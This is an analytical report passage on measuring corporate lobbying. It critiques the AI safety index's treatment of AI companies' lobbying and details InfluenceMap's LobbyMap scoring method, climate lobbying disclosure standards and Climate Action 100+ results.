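The main objection to using the index to judge lobbying is that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for regulation. Axios reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, responded to the July 2026 results by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". When the December 2025 edition came out, he partly blamed the danger on a lack of regulation, according to The American Bazaar. The institute says openly that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

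The campaigning also affects what the index measures. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company might have declined to sign because it thought the ban unwise or unenforceable, which has little to do with how much information it shares.

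The institute replies that independent reviewers set the grades. The reviewers are volunteers, mostly university professors, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They also do not simply reward the institute's political allies. Anthropic supported more of the state safety laws than its rivals did, but one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat on pausing development had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

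This answers the charge that the institute adjusts grades to suit its campaigns, but not the charge that the design of the index favors regulation. The institute chooses the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, collects the evidence and writes the grading scale. Some reviewers also share its outlook. David Krueger, one of the seven, called companies' "lack of progress towards credible AI Safety plans" scandalous in a comment the institute published with the results.

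The objection is stronger for lobbying than for most of the index. People who disagree about regulation can still agree on whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but not on whether endorsing SB 53 deserves a higher grade than opposing it. Someone who thinks SB 53 is a bad law could accept every fact on the evidence sheet and still reverse the ranking, so the facts are useful to more people than the grades are.

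### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It uses four headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing how the company manages them. The Future of Life Institute adopted these headings for the frameworks domain of its own scorecard. None of them covers lobbying, so a company could have the best-rated framework while lobbying against laws that would make it binding.

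AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute describes it as detailed and technical, and uses its record of companies' safety research. That record has no bearing on lobbying. The site has not been updated since September 15, 2025, so however much weight its criteria give to companies' policy positions, its scores cannot reflect the fight over Illinois's SB 315, the preemption bills of 2026 or Anthropic's leaked draft.

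*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the scorecard closest to a test of lobbying disclosure, because it scores companies on how much they disclose. Earlier editions concentrated on the companies' technology, while the 2025 edition gives more attention to how they operate. Lobbying would count as part of how a company operates, but a high score is evidence of open lobbying only if one of the indicators specifically covers it. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 edition used an earlier version of the Stanford index as an indicator alongside lobbying, so the institute evidently didn't regard one as a substitute for the other.

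The Stanford index's researchers ask each company for a report on its own disclosures. In 2025, they had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. This method works for facts a company has published, but not for private lobbying.

Wang, Huang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments does not count lobbying either. Companies scored between 13% and 83%, but none of the commitments concerned what a company would ask of legislators, so a company could have scored 100% while trying to defeat AI safety bills.

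## How the climate tracker LobbyMap scores lobbying

LobbyMap is the most developed example of a lobbying tracker. The think tank InfluenceMap has run it since 2015 to show whether companies support or oppose climate policy. It covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores*. Unlike the AI scorecards, LobbyMap scores lobbying separately, and readers can click through from a company's score to the documents it is based on.

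### From a document to a score

LobbyMap's analysts use only public evidence, so they don't need a company's cooperation. They collect it from seven kinds of source:

- the company's website;
- its social media and other channels it controls;
- its answers to CDP, an investor-led survey on climate;
- its submissions to government consultations and records of its meetings with officials, some of which InfluenceMap gets through freedom of information requests;
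- reports in established media;
- statements by its chief executive or chair;
- its financial filings and calls with investors.

US lobbying filings are not on LobbyMap's list of sources because they don't clearly link spending to a particular climate rule, according to InfluenceMap's *FAQs*. But a filing can be useful if the filer volunteers more than the form requires. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025), which uses InfluenceMap's data, gives an example. One filer wrote under "specific lobbying issues" that it had lobbied in support of a bill to limit the US Environmental Protection Agency's power over vehicle technology. The item scored −2, the lowest possible score.

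The analysts sort the evidence under 13 questions. Four are broad, such as whether the company accepts the need for climate regulation. Seven cover types of policy, including carbon taxes, renewable energy and limits on greenhouse gases. The other two cover how open the company is about its own lobbying and that of its associations. The 13 questions and the seven sources form a matrix of 91 cells. For example, a letter to a regulator about a carbon tax goes in the cell for the carbon tax question and the consultation source.

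LobbyMap then scores each item of evidence from −2 to +2. The table below shows what the scores mean, with examples about the move away from fossil fuels, paraphrased from Kolli and colleagues.

| Score | Compared with climate science | Compared with a government proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Agrees in detail | Strongly supports it or asks for a stronger version | The EU should end coal use around 2030, gas in the mid-2030s and oil by 2040 |
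| +1 | Broadly agrees | Supports it in general terms | Society must phase out oil, gas and coal as soon as possible |
| 0 | Unclear | Unclear | Britain needs a managed transition and should use its own oil and gas meanwhile |
| −1 | Appears to disagree | Does not support it, or attaches conditions that would weaken it | Specialty oil products will keep an important role in the economy |
| −2 | Contradicts it | Opposes it | The US government should strongly support continued oil and gas development |

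The score depends on how a company's position would affect the policy, whether or not the company says it supports the policy. Several businesses wrote to North Carolina legislators to complain that part of a renewable energy bill would make it harder for them to buy renewable power. Their letter scored +2 because the change they wanted would have strengthened the bill. The coal company Peabody supported a federal rule on power plant emissions but scored −2, presumably because the rule was a weaker replacement for an existing one.

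Conditional support is harder to score. On an early InfluenceMap methodology page, a company scores 0 if it supports renewable energy legislation on condition that the government reviews it every year, and −1 if it supports emissions trading but asks for exceptions that outweigh the support. Analysts work from written guidelines for each cell, but they still have to judge when the exceptions outweigh the support.

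Analysts also rate each item's importance from 0 to 10, compared with other items from the same source on the same policy, so that a passing remark counts less than a detailed request to officials. A cell's score combines its items' scores, importance and age. Evidence more than five years old does not count, and only evidence from the last three years carries much weight.

LobbyMap also weights the cells differently. Consultation submissions and executives' statements have the most weight among the sources, and questions about specific policies outweigh broad ones. The weights vary by industry, so limits on greenhouse gases count for more in a carmaker's score.

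These choices are sensible, because a submission to a regulator is much closer to lobbying than a slogan on a website. But InfluenceMap illustrates the weights with shades of blue, and an older version of its *FAQs* calls the algorithm proprietary, so a reader can check any single item but would struggle to recompute a company's total.

### Two benchmarks

LobbyMap uses two outside benchmarks to decide what counts as support. One is climate science as summarized by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. The other is the proposals of government bodies responsible for carrying out their countries' plans under the Paris Agreement.

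The science benchmark is the default and applies to most of the evidence. Analysts use it for general statements, such as claims about the future role of natural gas, and for policies that a region's government has not yet proposed. The government benchmark takes over when a company comments on a specific proposal that meets four conditions:

- a government body with a mandate to act on climate has clearly set it out;
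- it is still close to what that body originally intended;
- the government remains in the Paris Agreement;
- it does not clearly conflict with the IPCC's findings.

For Australian federal policy, for instance, analysts use the Climate Change Authority's recommendations, according to InfluenceMap's *FAQ* for its Australian platform. They would not use a November 2019 proposal from the US Environmental Protection Agency, because by then the US government had rejected the Paris Agreement.

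If the benchmark were the latest text, lobbyists could get a bill weakened, endorse the result, and score as supporters. The condition about original intent prevents this by making the original proposal the benchmark, but analysts have to decide when lobbying has changed a proposal so much that it no longer qualifies.

InfluenceMap calls the method "policy neutral" because its analysts judge companies against outside standards, not their own views of which policies are good. That is largely fair, since anyone can look up the standard and dispute how the analysts applied it. But choosing and interpreting the standard involves judgment. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, while InfluenceMap prefers IPCC findings on how to meet the 1.5°C limit with little or no overshoot. A company that argued for slower emissions cuts and a slightly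 higher temperature limit could therefore score lower for a position that the agreement arguably allows.

The science can also change. *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Morio and Manning) reports a reviewer's warning that a solution popular one year may later prove ineffective. A tracker should therefore record which version of the benchmark its analysts used for each score. InfluenceMap's Australian platform partly does this by applying benchmarks from the IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5°C only to later statements.

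### The four outputs

LobbyMap publishes four main results for each company. Associations get all of them except the relationship score.

| Output | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Organization score (0–100) | The company's direct lobbying | Above 75: broad support; 50 to 75: mixed; below 50: increasingly opposed |
| Relationship score (0–100) | Lobbying by its associations | Same thresholds |
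| Engagement intensity (0–100) | How actively it lobbies, on either side | Above 25: highly active; above 12: active; below 5: no organization score |
| Performance band (A+ to F) | Direct and indirect lobbying combined | A+ to B: broad support; B- to D+: mixed; D to F: increasingly opposed |

Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to cut emissions, uses the first two scores and the band to judge whether companies meet its criteria. Under the method that InfluenceMap (2024) published for the group, a company with a score of 75 or more meets the criteria, one with 50 to 74 partly meets them, and one below 50 fails.

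InfluenceMap's current methodology describes the calculation of the organization score in words. The early methodology page gives a numerical example, but it doesn't fit the 0 to 100 scale. At that time the matrix had 12 questions and eight sources, or 96 cells. Three cells don't apply to the example company, so it can earn at most 2 points in each of the other 93, or 186 in total. It earns 71, and the page gives its score as 71/186 = 38%, ignoring weights for simplicity.

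On that arithmetic, a company with a 0 in every cell would score 0%, and a company that opposed everything would score −100%, even though 0% is supposed to mean full opposition. If the scale instead runs evenly from −186 points to +186, the example company scores (71 + 186)/372 = 69%. The company would count as an opponent of climate policy under the first method but as having a mixed record under the second.

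The even scale is probably closer to InfluenceMap's current method, because it converts an average item score of 0 to 50 and an average of +1 to 75, which are the two published thresholds. A new tracker should publish its conversion formula so that readers don't have to work it out.

The organization score also combines a company's position on climate policy with its transparency about lobbying, which two of the 13 questions cover. One company reported in CDP's survey which seven regulations it had discussed with policymakers. Kolli and colleagues list this as a −2 for transparency, presumably because the excerpt names the regulations without giving the company's position on them. A company can therefore lose points either for opposing climate policy or for explaining its lobbying badly, and the organization score doesn't show which.

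Engagement intensity is easier to interpret. Analysts calculate it by adding up the evidence in each cell, giving more weight to items that are important, recent or strongly worded in either direction. The older FAQs advise reading the organization score alongside engagement intensity, which indicates how much evidence the score rests on.

### How association memberships count

To calculate a relationship score, analysts first give each association an organization score, using the same method as for companies. They then rate the strength of the company's tie to the association from 1 to 10. A seat on the board or a key committee raises the rating, as does a small membership, because each member is likely to matter more. In one example from the early page, an association has 2,000 members, and the ten on its executive committee get a tie strength of 8, while ordinary members get 3.

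Analysts rate each association's influence by surveying businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups who know the politics of the country or region.

The early methodology page combines these ratings in a weighted average. InfluenceMap may have changed the details since, but its current description has the same ingredients:

relationship score = Σ(O × S × R) / Σ(S × R)

Here O is an association's organization score, S is the strength of the company's tie to it, and R is the association's influence. The symbol Σ means adding up over all the company's associations. The page's example has six of them:

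| Association | O | S | R | S × R | O × S × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 | 18.0 |
| Second | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Third | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 | 28.8 |
| Fourth | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Sixth | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | | 213 | 103.3 |

The relationship score is 103.3/213 = 48.5%, which is consistent with the 48% shown on the page. However, the page's printed subtotals, 108% and 205%, are wrong. Dividing the first by the second would give 53%.

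This company is just below the threshold of 50. If it left the second association, which opposes almost all climate policy, its score would rise to 100.3/183 = 54.8%. It could also keep all its memberships and publicly disagree with the third association, because InfluenceMap lowers the strength of a tie when a company clearly states that it disagrees with an association on climate policy. If such a statement cut that tie from 9 to 5, the company's score would be 90.5/181 = 50.0%, and Climate Action 100+ would move it from failing to partly meeting the criteria.

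A company deserves some credit for publicly disagreeing with an association it belongs to, but it would still be paying the association and might still sit on its board. A tracker that gives credit for such statements should check that the company acts on them.

The last formula on the early page combines the two scores:

overall rating = (1 − W) × organization score + W × relationship score

W is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the associations count. It depends on the strength of the ties, the influence of the associations and how many of them there are, so that one or two memberships don't dominate a company's rating. The page doesn't give the algorithm for W, although the value of W can change a company's grade. With an organization score of 80 and the relationship score of 48.5 from the example, a company's overall rating would be 76.9 (a B, which counts as broad support)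 if W were 0.1, but 70.6 (a B-, which counts as mixed) if W were 0.3.

The overall rating determines the performance band. Because the band combines the organization and relationship scores, it hides the gap between them, which is often more useful. A company whose organization score is much higher than its relationship score belongs to associations that lobby against its own position.

LobbyMap's relationship scores cover only industry associations. InfluenceMap leaves out think tanks and lobbying consultancies because many disclose too little for analysts to track their ties to companies consistently. Its database of associations is also incomplete, so a company's score may not reflect every association it belongs to.

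### Why silence costs nothing

Most companies have no evidence in many of their 91 cells. Analysts mark a cell "not applicable" if its source doesn't apply to the company, and "not scored" if they searched and found nothing. In either case, the software divides all of the cell's weight equally among the other cells for the same question.

The rule against penalizing silence is fair to companies that have no reason to take a position. A retailer shouldn't lose points for failing to comment on vehicle emissions, and a company that doesn't answer CDP's survey shouldn't automatically count as an opponent. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* defends the rule on these grounds.

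But the rule treats a company that lobbies in private the same as one that doesn't lobby. Suppose a company praises carbon taxes on its website and on social media, scoring +1 for each, but opposes one in a public consultation, scoring −2. If the three cells had equal weight, its average would be 0, or 50 on a linear scale from 0 to 100. If it instead made the same objection just as hard in an unrecorded meeting, the consultation cell would be empty and its average would rise to +1, or 75. In practice the difference would be larger, because consultations have more weight than websites.

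The visible evidence probably leans in companies' favor. Morio and Manning built a dataset of more than 10,000 LobbyMap documents and found that the scores tended to be positive. They suggest this may be because companies want to improve their reputations.

LobbyMap has two partial safeguards. The first is the minimum intensity of 5, below which a company gets no organization score. This stops analysts from grading a company on a few press releases. InfluenceMap is inconsistent about what an intensity below 5 means. In its general guidance, it treats this as a sign that the company does little lobbying on climate, but in its method for Climate Action 100+, it calls the company "insufficiently transparent" about its lobbying. Either could be true, because the measure counts only lobbying that analysts can see.

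InfluenceMap also publishes conflicting rules on whether a company with such low intensity gets a performance band. Its current methodology withholds the band only if evidence is missing on both the company and its associations, while its FAQs withhold it from any company with an intensity below 5. The methodology's rule is better for catching companies that do little lobbying themselves, because their band can still reflect their associations' lobbying.

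As a second safeguard, InfluenceMap runs a separate check on disclosure for Climate Action 100+, comparing what a company publishes about its lobbying with what analysts have found. A company gets full marks if it leaves out no more than one significant item, and partial marks if it leaves out more. It fails if it publishes only general statements, such as support for the Paris Agreement. The check penalizes companies for concealing lobbying that analysts know about, but it can't detect lobbying that left no public trace.

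### What InfluenceMap says the scores cannot show

InfluenceMap acknowledges several limits. LobbyMap doesn't measure how much influence a company has, since that would require far more evidence about cause and effect. A company with a score of 20 may have lobbied hard against a carbon tax without changing any votes. The platform also can't show how a company decided what to lobby for. InfluenceMap compares corporate lobbying to an iceberg, with private meetings and financial transactions hidden below the waterline.

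The scores are also less reliable for companies that rarely lobby on climate. The older FAQs say that a single piece of evidence could distort the score of a retailer or telecommunications company, and call the method an "imperfect system" in this respect. They advise users to read the evidence before relying on the overall score and to compare companies within an industry. Comparing BMW with Google, for example, may not be meaningful.

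LobbyMap's analysts find more evidence where governments publish consultation responses, so they will have less on a company that operates mainly where governments don't publish them. LobbyMap also gives each company only one organization score for the whole world. BP's score, for example, combines its lobbying in the United States, the European Union, Australia and elsewhere. A company that supported climate policy in Europe and fought it in America could therefore look moderate in both.

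### How far outsiders have tested the scores

InfluenceMap says its system should produce results that are "identical and replicable regardless of who engages in the scoring process". The obvious test is to have two analysts score the same items separately and see how often they agree. Morio and Manning point out that their data don't include such a study, so they don't know how much experts would agree. They add that the analysts' exact process is unknown and may contain biases they can't see.

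Morio and Manning tested whether software can reproduce the analysts' scores by training several language models to find evidence in company documents and score it. The best model often labeled items as supportive when the analysts had recorded an unclear or mixed position. That suggests the line between 0 and +1 is hard to draw, though the models also struggled with long documents.

Kolli and colleagues gave a language model the passages the analysts had picked out. It matched the analysts' exact score 34.5% of the time and the direction (support, opposition or neither) 67.3% of the time. These figures provide little evidence about the analysts' reliability, because the model was small even for 2025, with four billion parameters, and the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests a test of only about 55 items. The researchers recommend keeping human experts in charge,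 but they describe the existing manual process as "susceptible to human error".

Better evidence that the scores measure something real comes from a separate measure of American companies' climate lobbying. In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) identified 28,290 climate-related reports among 288,596 federal lobbying reports. Since the reports rarely show which side a company took, they inferred it from political donations by the company's executives or lobbyists. They classified the lobbying as more likely to oppose climate action if the donations went mainly to Republicans, and more likely to support it if they went mainly to Democrats.

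This crude method works only on an issue that divides the parties as sharply as climate does, but its results were consistently in line with InfluenceMap's. The two measures use largely different evidence, so their agreement is unlikely to result from how analysts read company statements.

The agreement is still weaker support than it seems, because Leippold and colleagues used InfluenceMap's scores to check their own measure and so assumed the scores were a reasonable standard. Markus Leippold also worked on the language model study with InfluenceMap's data, which makes the check less independent. And two measures can agree that oil companies oppose climate policy more than technology companies do, but disagree about which of two oil companies opposes it more. A tracker with only a handful of companies in one industry would depend on those finer distinctions, and a published test of agreement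 between analysts would be more informative about them.

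## What lobbying disclosure standards in other fields require, and whether they work

LobbyMap can score only lobbying that is publicly visible, so climate investors have also asked companies to report on their own lobbying. Their demands are detailed, but few companies meet them. In October 2025, only 1% of 164 large emitters gave a fully accurate account of their climate lobbying. It is much less clear whether reporting changes what companies lobby for, because most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to report.

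### The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying

The Global Standard came out in March 2022. Three investors led the work on it: the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board. The consultancy Chronos Sustainability helped them develop it, and their advisers included InfluenceMap and the London School of Economics. According to Chronos Sustainability's *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying calls on companies to align* (2022), two public consultations drew more than 220 responses from investors, companies and others in 19 countries.

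The standard has 14 indicators in four groups, which ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying* lists as policy and commitment, governance, action and disclosure. The "1.5°C goal" in the table comes from the Paris Agreement.

| Group | | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | Publicly commit to align all its climate lobbying with the 1.5°C goal |
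| | 2 | Apply that commitment to every subsidiary, business area and country |
| | 3 | Publicly commit to take steps so that its associations, alliances and coalitions lobby in line with the goal |
| Governance | 4 | Make the board responsible for oversight |
| | 5 | Make a senior manager responsible for day-to-day practice |
| | 6 | Check all its direct and indirect lobbying against the goal every year |
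| | 7 | Set up a process for consulting stakeholders about its lobbying |
| | 8 | Have a clear framework for dealing with associations whose positions conflict with the goal |
| Action | 9 | Publish a detailed yearly review of its own lobbying and that of the bodies it belongs to or supports |
| | 10 | Acknowledge any conflicts with the goal and report what it did about them |
| | 11 | Create or join coalitions that lobby for the goal |
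| Disclosure | 12 | Name every association, alliance and coalition it supports that lobbies on climate |
| | 13 | State what it pays each of them a year, and where it sits on the board or takes an active role |
| | 14 | Publish its view of how its lobbying has affected climate policy and its own transition plans |

Indicators 9 and 10 make up the misalignment review. A company could meet all five governance indicators without revealing its position on any law.

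The wording leaves some gaps. The review has to cover think tanks that a company funds, but indicators 12 and 13 mention only associations, alliances and coalitions, so a company could keep its payments to think tanks private. No indicator explicitly requires a company to publish its letters to officials, a list of its meetings with them or the cost of its own lobbyists, and "detailed" is undefined.

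InfluenceMap's *Template for Corporate Disclosure on Climate Policy Engagement* (2023) is more specific. For each policy area, a company states its general position, what it asked for on particular policies, whether those requests aligned with the 1.5°C goal and why, how it addressed any conflict, and what the outcome was. The company also links to the underlying documents. The form for associations adds yearly payments and the names of the people who represent the company on boards and committees. Separating the general position from the specific requests is useful because a company can support carbon pricing in principle but oppose the actual proposals.

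#### Why companies find it demanding

The standard measures companies against an outside goal, regardless of their own policies. Adam Kanzer of BNP Paribas Asset Management acknowledged at the launch that this would be relatively new for companies.

Many companies did not want the standard. *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022), the Interfaith Center's guide to the standard, reproduces a 2021 survey by ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote. Respondents were asked whether companies should at least report that their lobbying, and that of their associations, does not contradict the Paris Agreement. Among investors, 65% agreed, compared with 15% of a group made up mostly of public corporations. The standard was written after wide consultation, but it is mainly a list of what investors want.

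Hodgson and Rembert also looked through the disclosures of more than 70 companies for good examples. They found none for indicator 2, because no company clearly applied its commitment to all its subsidiaries, partnerships and joint ventures. Companies often scattered information across several documents, or reported the laws they had supported but not those they had opposed. Many American multinationals disclosed only their American lobbying. Only about half a dozen of the 60 or more companies with published reports had paid an outside firm to audit those reports.

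Companies also asked how to tell a trade association that opposes climate policy from one that objects to a particular bill for good reasons. Investors gave the example of the US Chamber of Commerce, which had made supportive statements about the Paris Agreement but had consistently opposed major climate policies over five years. They took that record as evidence of a general position. This test is sensible, but it needs several years of decisions on several bills, and a new field of law may not have produced that many.

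### What other standards require

*The Responsible Lobbying Framework* mostly covers how an organization lobbies rather than which side it takes. The consultancy Carnstone wrote it for the Meridian Institute, drawing heavily on Transparency International's work. It is meant to apply to both companies and campaign groups in any country, whatever the local lobbying law.

The nonprofit The Good Lobby ranked the Responsible Lobbying Framework second of 26 standards in its *Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2023). The framework requires an organization to control everyone who lobbies for it, whether employed or hired, paid or unpaid, through codes of conduct, training and regular performance assessments. *Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024) describes it as the only standard in the comparison that calls for "substantial public sanctions" against corporate lobbyists who break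 their company's rules. The ranking measures how much a standard requires, so a high rank is not evidence that companies comply.

GRI 415 is the Global Reporting Initiative's public policy standard, which companies use for sustainability reports. According to GRI's *Lobbying, influence and accountability*, companies should disclose their political contributions, in money or in kind, and the main issues they lobby on. The 2016 text also recommends that a company give its stance on those issues and describe any differences between its lobbying and its stated policies. Comparing the two is close to a test of honesty and needs no outside benchmark, but the disclosure is only recommended, and the company decides whether a difference exists.

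GRI has been revising its 2016 standard. A research paper prepared for the revision covers lobbying, trade association memberships and responsible political engagement. The exposure draft offers more guidance than the 2016 text, and its templates for presenting some of the information would make companies easier to compare.

The European Union has a legal requirement, ESRS G1-5, which is part of its sustainability reporting standards. Under the version adopted in 2023, a company has to report:

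- who on its governing bodies oversees its political activities;
- the value of its political contributions, by country and type of recipient;
- the main topics it lobbies on and, in brief, its main positions;
- its entry in the EU's lobbying register or a national equivalent.

The third item would fill the largest gap in American lobbying reports, which don't show which side a company took. But "main" and "in brief" give the company a lot of discretion over what to disclose, and the rule applies only if the company judges the subject material, meaning important enough to report. The EU has since narrowed its reporting law to cover far fewer companies.

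The Center for Political Accountability's CPA-Zicklin Index scores how far American companies disclose and control their political spending. The 2025 edition covered 494 companies in the S&P 500 and 489 other large companies, according to Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking Corporate Political Spending Practices & Disclosure*. Among the S&P 500, 112 companies scored at least 90%, up from 103 a year earlier, as Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2025) of the center report in *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*.

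High scores on political spending are therefore fairly common, while almost no company passes the climate tests. This is probably partly because the spending index has easier requirements. A company can publish a list of payments from its accounts without deciding whether any conflict with its values, and it can score high without disclosing its position on any bill.

A company that opposed every climate law could fully meet GRI 415, ESRS G1-5 and the CPA-Zicklin criteria by accurately reporting its opposition and its payments, but it could not meet the Global Standard. The Global Standard is therefore more demanding, and also harder to copy in a field without an agreed goal.

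### How Climate Action 100+ checks what companies report

InfluenceMap also runs two tests for Climate Action 100+, the investor group that uses LobbyMap's scores. Both are based on the Global Standard. The first checks whether a company describes its lobbying accurately, and the second checks whether its misalignment review is sound.

#### Is the account accurate?

The accuracy test compares a company's account with LobbyMap's evidence, both for its own lobbying and for that of each association active on climate policy. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Disclosures on Climate Policy Engagement* (2024) gives the Italian energy company Enel as a model for disclosing direct lobbying. Enel published its positions on particular policies across several continents, with links to its submissions to governments. BP's website let readers sort its submissions by place, date and topic, but BP passed only in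 part because it had left out significant lobbying that analysts knew about.

The model for disclosing indirect lobbying was Unilever, which linked to LobbyMap's own profiles of the associations Unilever belonged to. The links gave investors accurate information, but InfluenceMap already had all of it. The test also gives a company no obvious reward for revealing a private meeting.

#### Is the review sound?

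The second test has seven parts. Three cover the company's process: whether it reviews its lobbying every year, how it decides what counts as aligned, and what it will do about conflicts. For the other four, which cover results, analysts check whether the company found every conflict in their database and whether it acted on each one, with separate checks for its own lobbying and its associations' lobbying.

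The Spanish utility Iberdrola has one of the clearest procedures for dealing with conflicts with associations it belongs to. It raises the problem with the association, sends a "notification of dissatisfaction", and then warns that it may leave. If the association has not produced a credible plan within 12 months, Iberdrola will publicly state its disagreement, ask the association to stay out of the issue, or suspend or end its membership. The deadline makes the threat to leave more believable, but a public statement alone would satisfy the policy.

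InfluenceMap found that, as of October 2024, no company had identified a conflict in its own direct lobbying. Danone reviewed 12 of its own positions and judged them all aligned, which matched InfluenceMap's evidence. The South African energy company Sasol reviewed five and also found no conflicts, but InfluenceMap's database contained some. Companies were more willing to criticize their associations. Unilever reviewed 27 and judged one misaligned and ten partly aligned.

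This is what one would expect from a self-assessment. Criticizing an association carries little risk for a company, but admitting that its own lobbyists worked against its commitments invites questions about who approved the work. Companies also choose their own positions and may sincerely think those positions are consistent. Either way, outsiders shouldn't rely on a company to report its own contradictions, so the facts in a review are more useful to them than the company's conclusions.

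Even the part on associations can require only mild action. Unilever was the only company to pass that part. It planned to respond to the misaligned association, the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce & Industry, by writing to say that the chamber's positions were not Unilever's.

#### How many companies pass

The results below come from Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025), which cover 164 companies. The first row, for comparison, shows whether companies and their associations actually lobbied in line with the Paris Agreement.

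| Test | Met | Partly met | Not met | No review published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement | 2% | 74% | 23% | – |
| Accurate account of lobbying | 1% | 54% | 45% | – |
| Sound misalignment review | 2% | 24% | 13% | 61% |

One company is 0.6% of the total, so the figures in the first column represent three or four companies at most. Most companies failed the review test because they hadn't published a review. Of the 39% that had published one, roughly one in 20 passed, three in five partly passed and a third failed.

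The accuracy figure probably understates how well companies report their own lobbying, because the test also covers their industry associations. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) assessed the two separately for a broader group of 450 companies that lobby on climate. Nearly three-quarters disclosed something about their direct lobbying, and 15% gave a complete and accurate account of it. Nearly 90% disclosed little or nothing of value about their associations.

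Companies can more easily than outsiders find out what their associations lobby for, so ignorance is a poor excuse. But a large company may belong to dozens of associations in many countries, and checking each one takes work.

InfluenceMap is now the only examiner. It took over part of the review assessment from a London School of Economics center in 2025, and Climate Action 100+ (2026) announced in April that InfluenceMap would assess all the lobbying measures from the 2026 round. A single examiner will be more consistent, but nobody else will be assessing the same companies and able to catch its errors. InfluenceMap also has a stake in the policy when it argues, in the 2025 briefing, that governments should make such disclosure compulsory.

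### Does disclosure change lobbying?

Some companies have left trade associations after reviewing their memberships. Total (now TotalEnergies) left the American Petroleum Institute in 2021 after such a review, and gave the institute's support for weaker methane rules as one reason. The review plausibly contributed to the decision, because it made the company compare its position with the institute's and publish the result.

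But companies also leave associations without a review. Apple and the utility PG&E left the US Chamber of Commerce over its climate lobbying in 2009 (Trellis, *This is what ‘responsible’ climate lobbying looks like*), more than a decade before the Global Standard. A company that is already unhappy with an association may publish a critical review as it leaves.

Leaving one association also doesn't show what a company does through the others. In November 2026, Marchand and Jordan (2026) reported in *French Oil Giant Backs Dozens of Lobby Groups Fighting New Methane Rules* that TotalEnergies funds groups working to delay, weaken or dismantle methane regulation, though it has won praise for voluntarily acting to cut its methane emissions. The article appeared in DeSmog, a news site that campaigns against climate misinformation. Funding a group doesn't prove that a company, whether in oil or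 AI, agrees with everything the group does. Still, the case shows why a well-publicized departure or a good record on emissions is weak evidence about a company's lobbying as a whole.

The Climate Action 100+ results show a similar gap on a larger scale. In 2025, 39% of companies had published a review but only 2% lobbied fully in line with the Paris Agreement, so at least 37% had published a review without being fully aligned. Most of these companies were partly aligned, and some may have improved. The figures show only that a company can publish a review and still oppose climate policy.

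#### What the trends show

InfluenceMap found that the share of companies whose overall lobbying was misaligned fell from 29% in 2023 to 23% in 2024. Its *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) credits investor pressure with helping to bring about several improvements. A record 69 of the 165 companies were then reporting on efforts to find and address conflicts with their associations.

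The timing fits, but most of the improvement came from associations. If an association changes its position, every member's relationship score rises, even if the member published nothing. The association might have changed because of pressure from members, a new government or a new chief executive. In 2025 the misaligned share stayed at 23%, and the share of companies fully in line with the Paris Agreement fell from 4% to 2%.

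Selection is also a problem, as InfluenceMap (2025) acknowledges. Isabella Wolday-Myers, who leads its work with investors, said that progress on reporting seemed to come mainly from companies "already advocating for science-aligned policy". If so, companies with good reports would tend to lobby for such policy even if the reports had no effect on their lobbying.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between regions. In Europe, 69% of the Climate Action 100+ companies had published a review. InfluenceMap thinks that active investors and EU reporting rules probably explain Europe's greater openness. European voters and governments are also more favorable to climate policy, which could affect both what companies report and how they lobby.

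#### A study with a control group

A study described by LSE tried to isolate the effect of Climate Action 100+ by examining how the group chose its target companies and comparing them with similar companies it had not targeted. The researchers used a language-processing model to assess climate disclosures and collected new data on how ambitious emissions targets were.

Researchers found that being targeted by investors had no significant effect on companies' climate disclosures or on immediate reductions in their carbon intensity (emissions relative to output). Targeted companies did set more ambitious medium- and long-term emissions targets, but this effect was concentrated among companies that investors had picked at their own discretion.

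This is better evidence than a trend, because the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the campaign. But it covers climate disclosure as a whole, which is much broader than disclosure about lobbying, so the campaign may have changed lobbying disclosure without visibly changing the total. The concentration among hand-picked companies could mean that investors worked harder on those companies or that they chose the ones most likely to respond. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects investor pressure alone to make companies more open, and the one clear change was in promises about the future.

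#### Which studies could show cause

Comparing companies that report with companies that don't cannot show the effect of reporting, because the two groups differ in other ways. Following the same companies before and after their first report is only a little better, because the law, the government or the management may have changed at the same time. Stories of companies leaving associations show how a review might work, but not how often reviews work.

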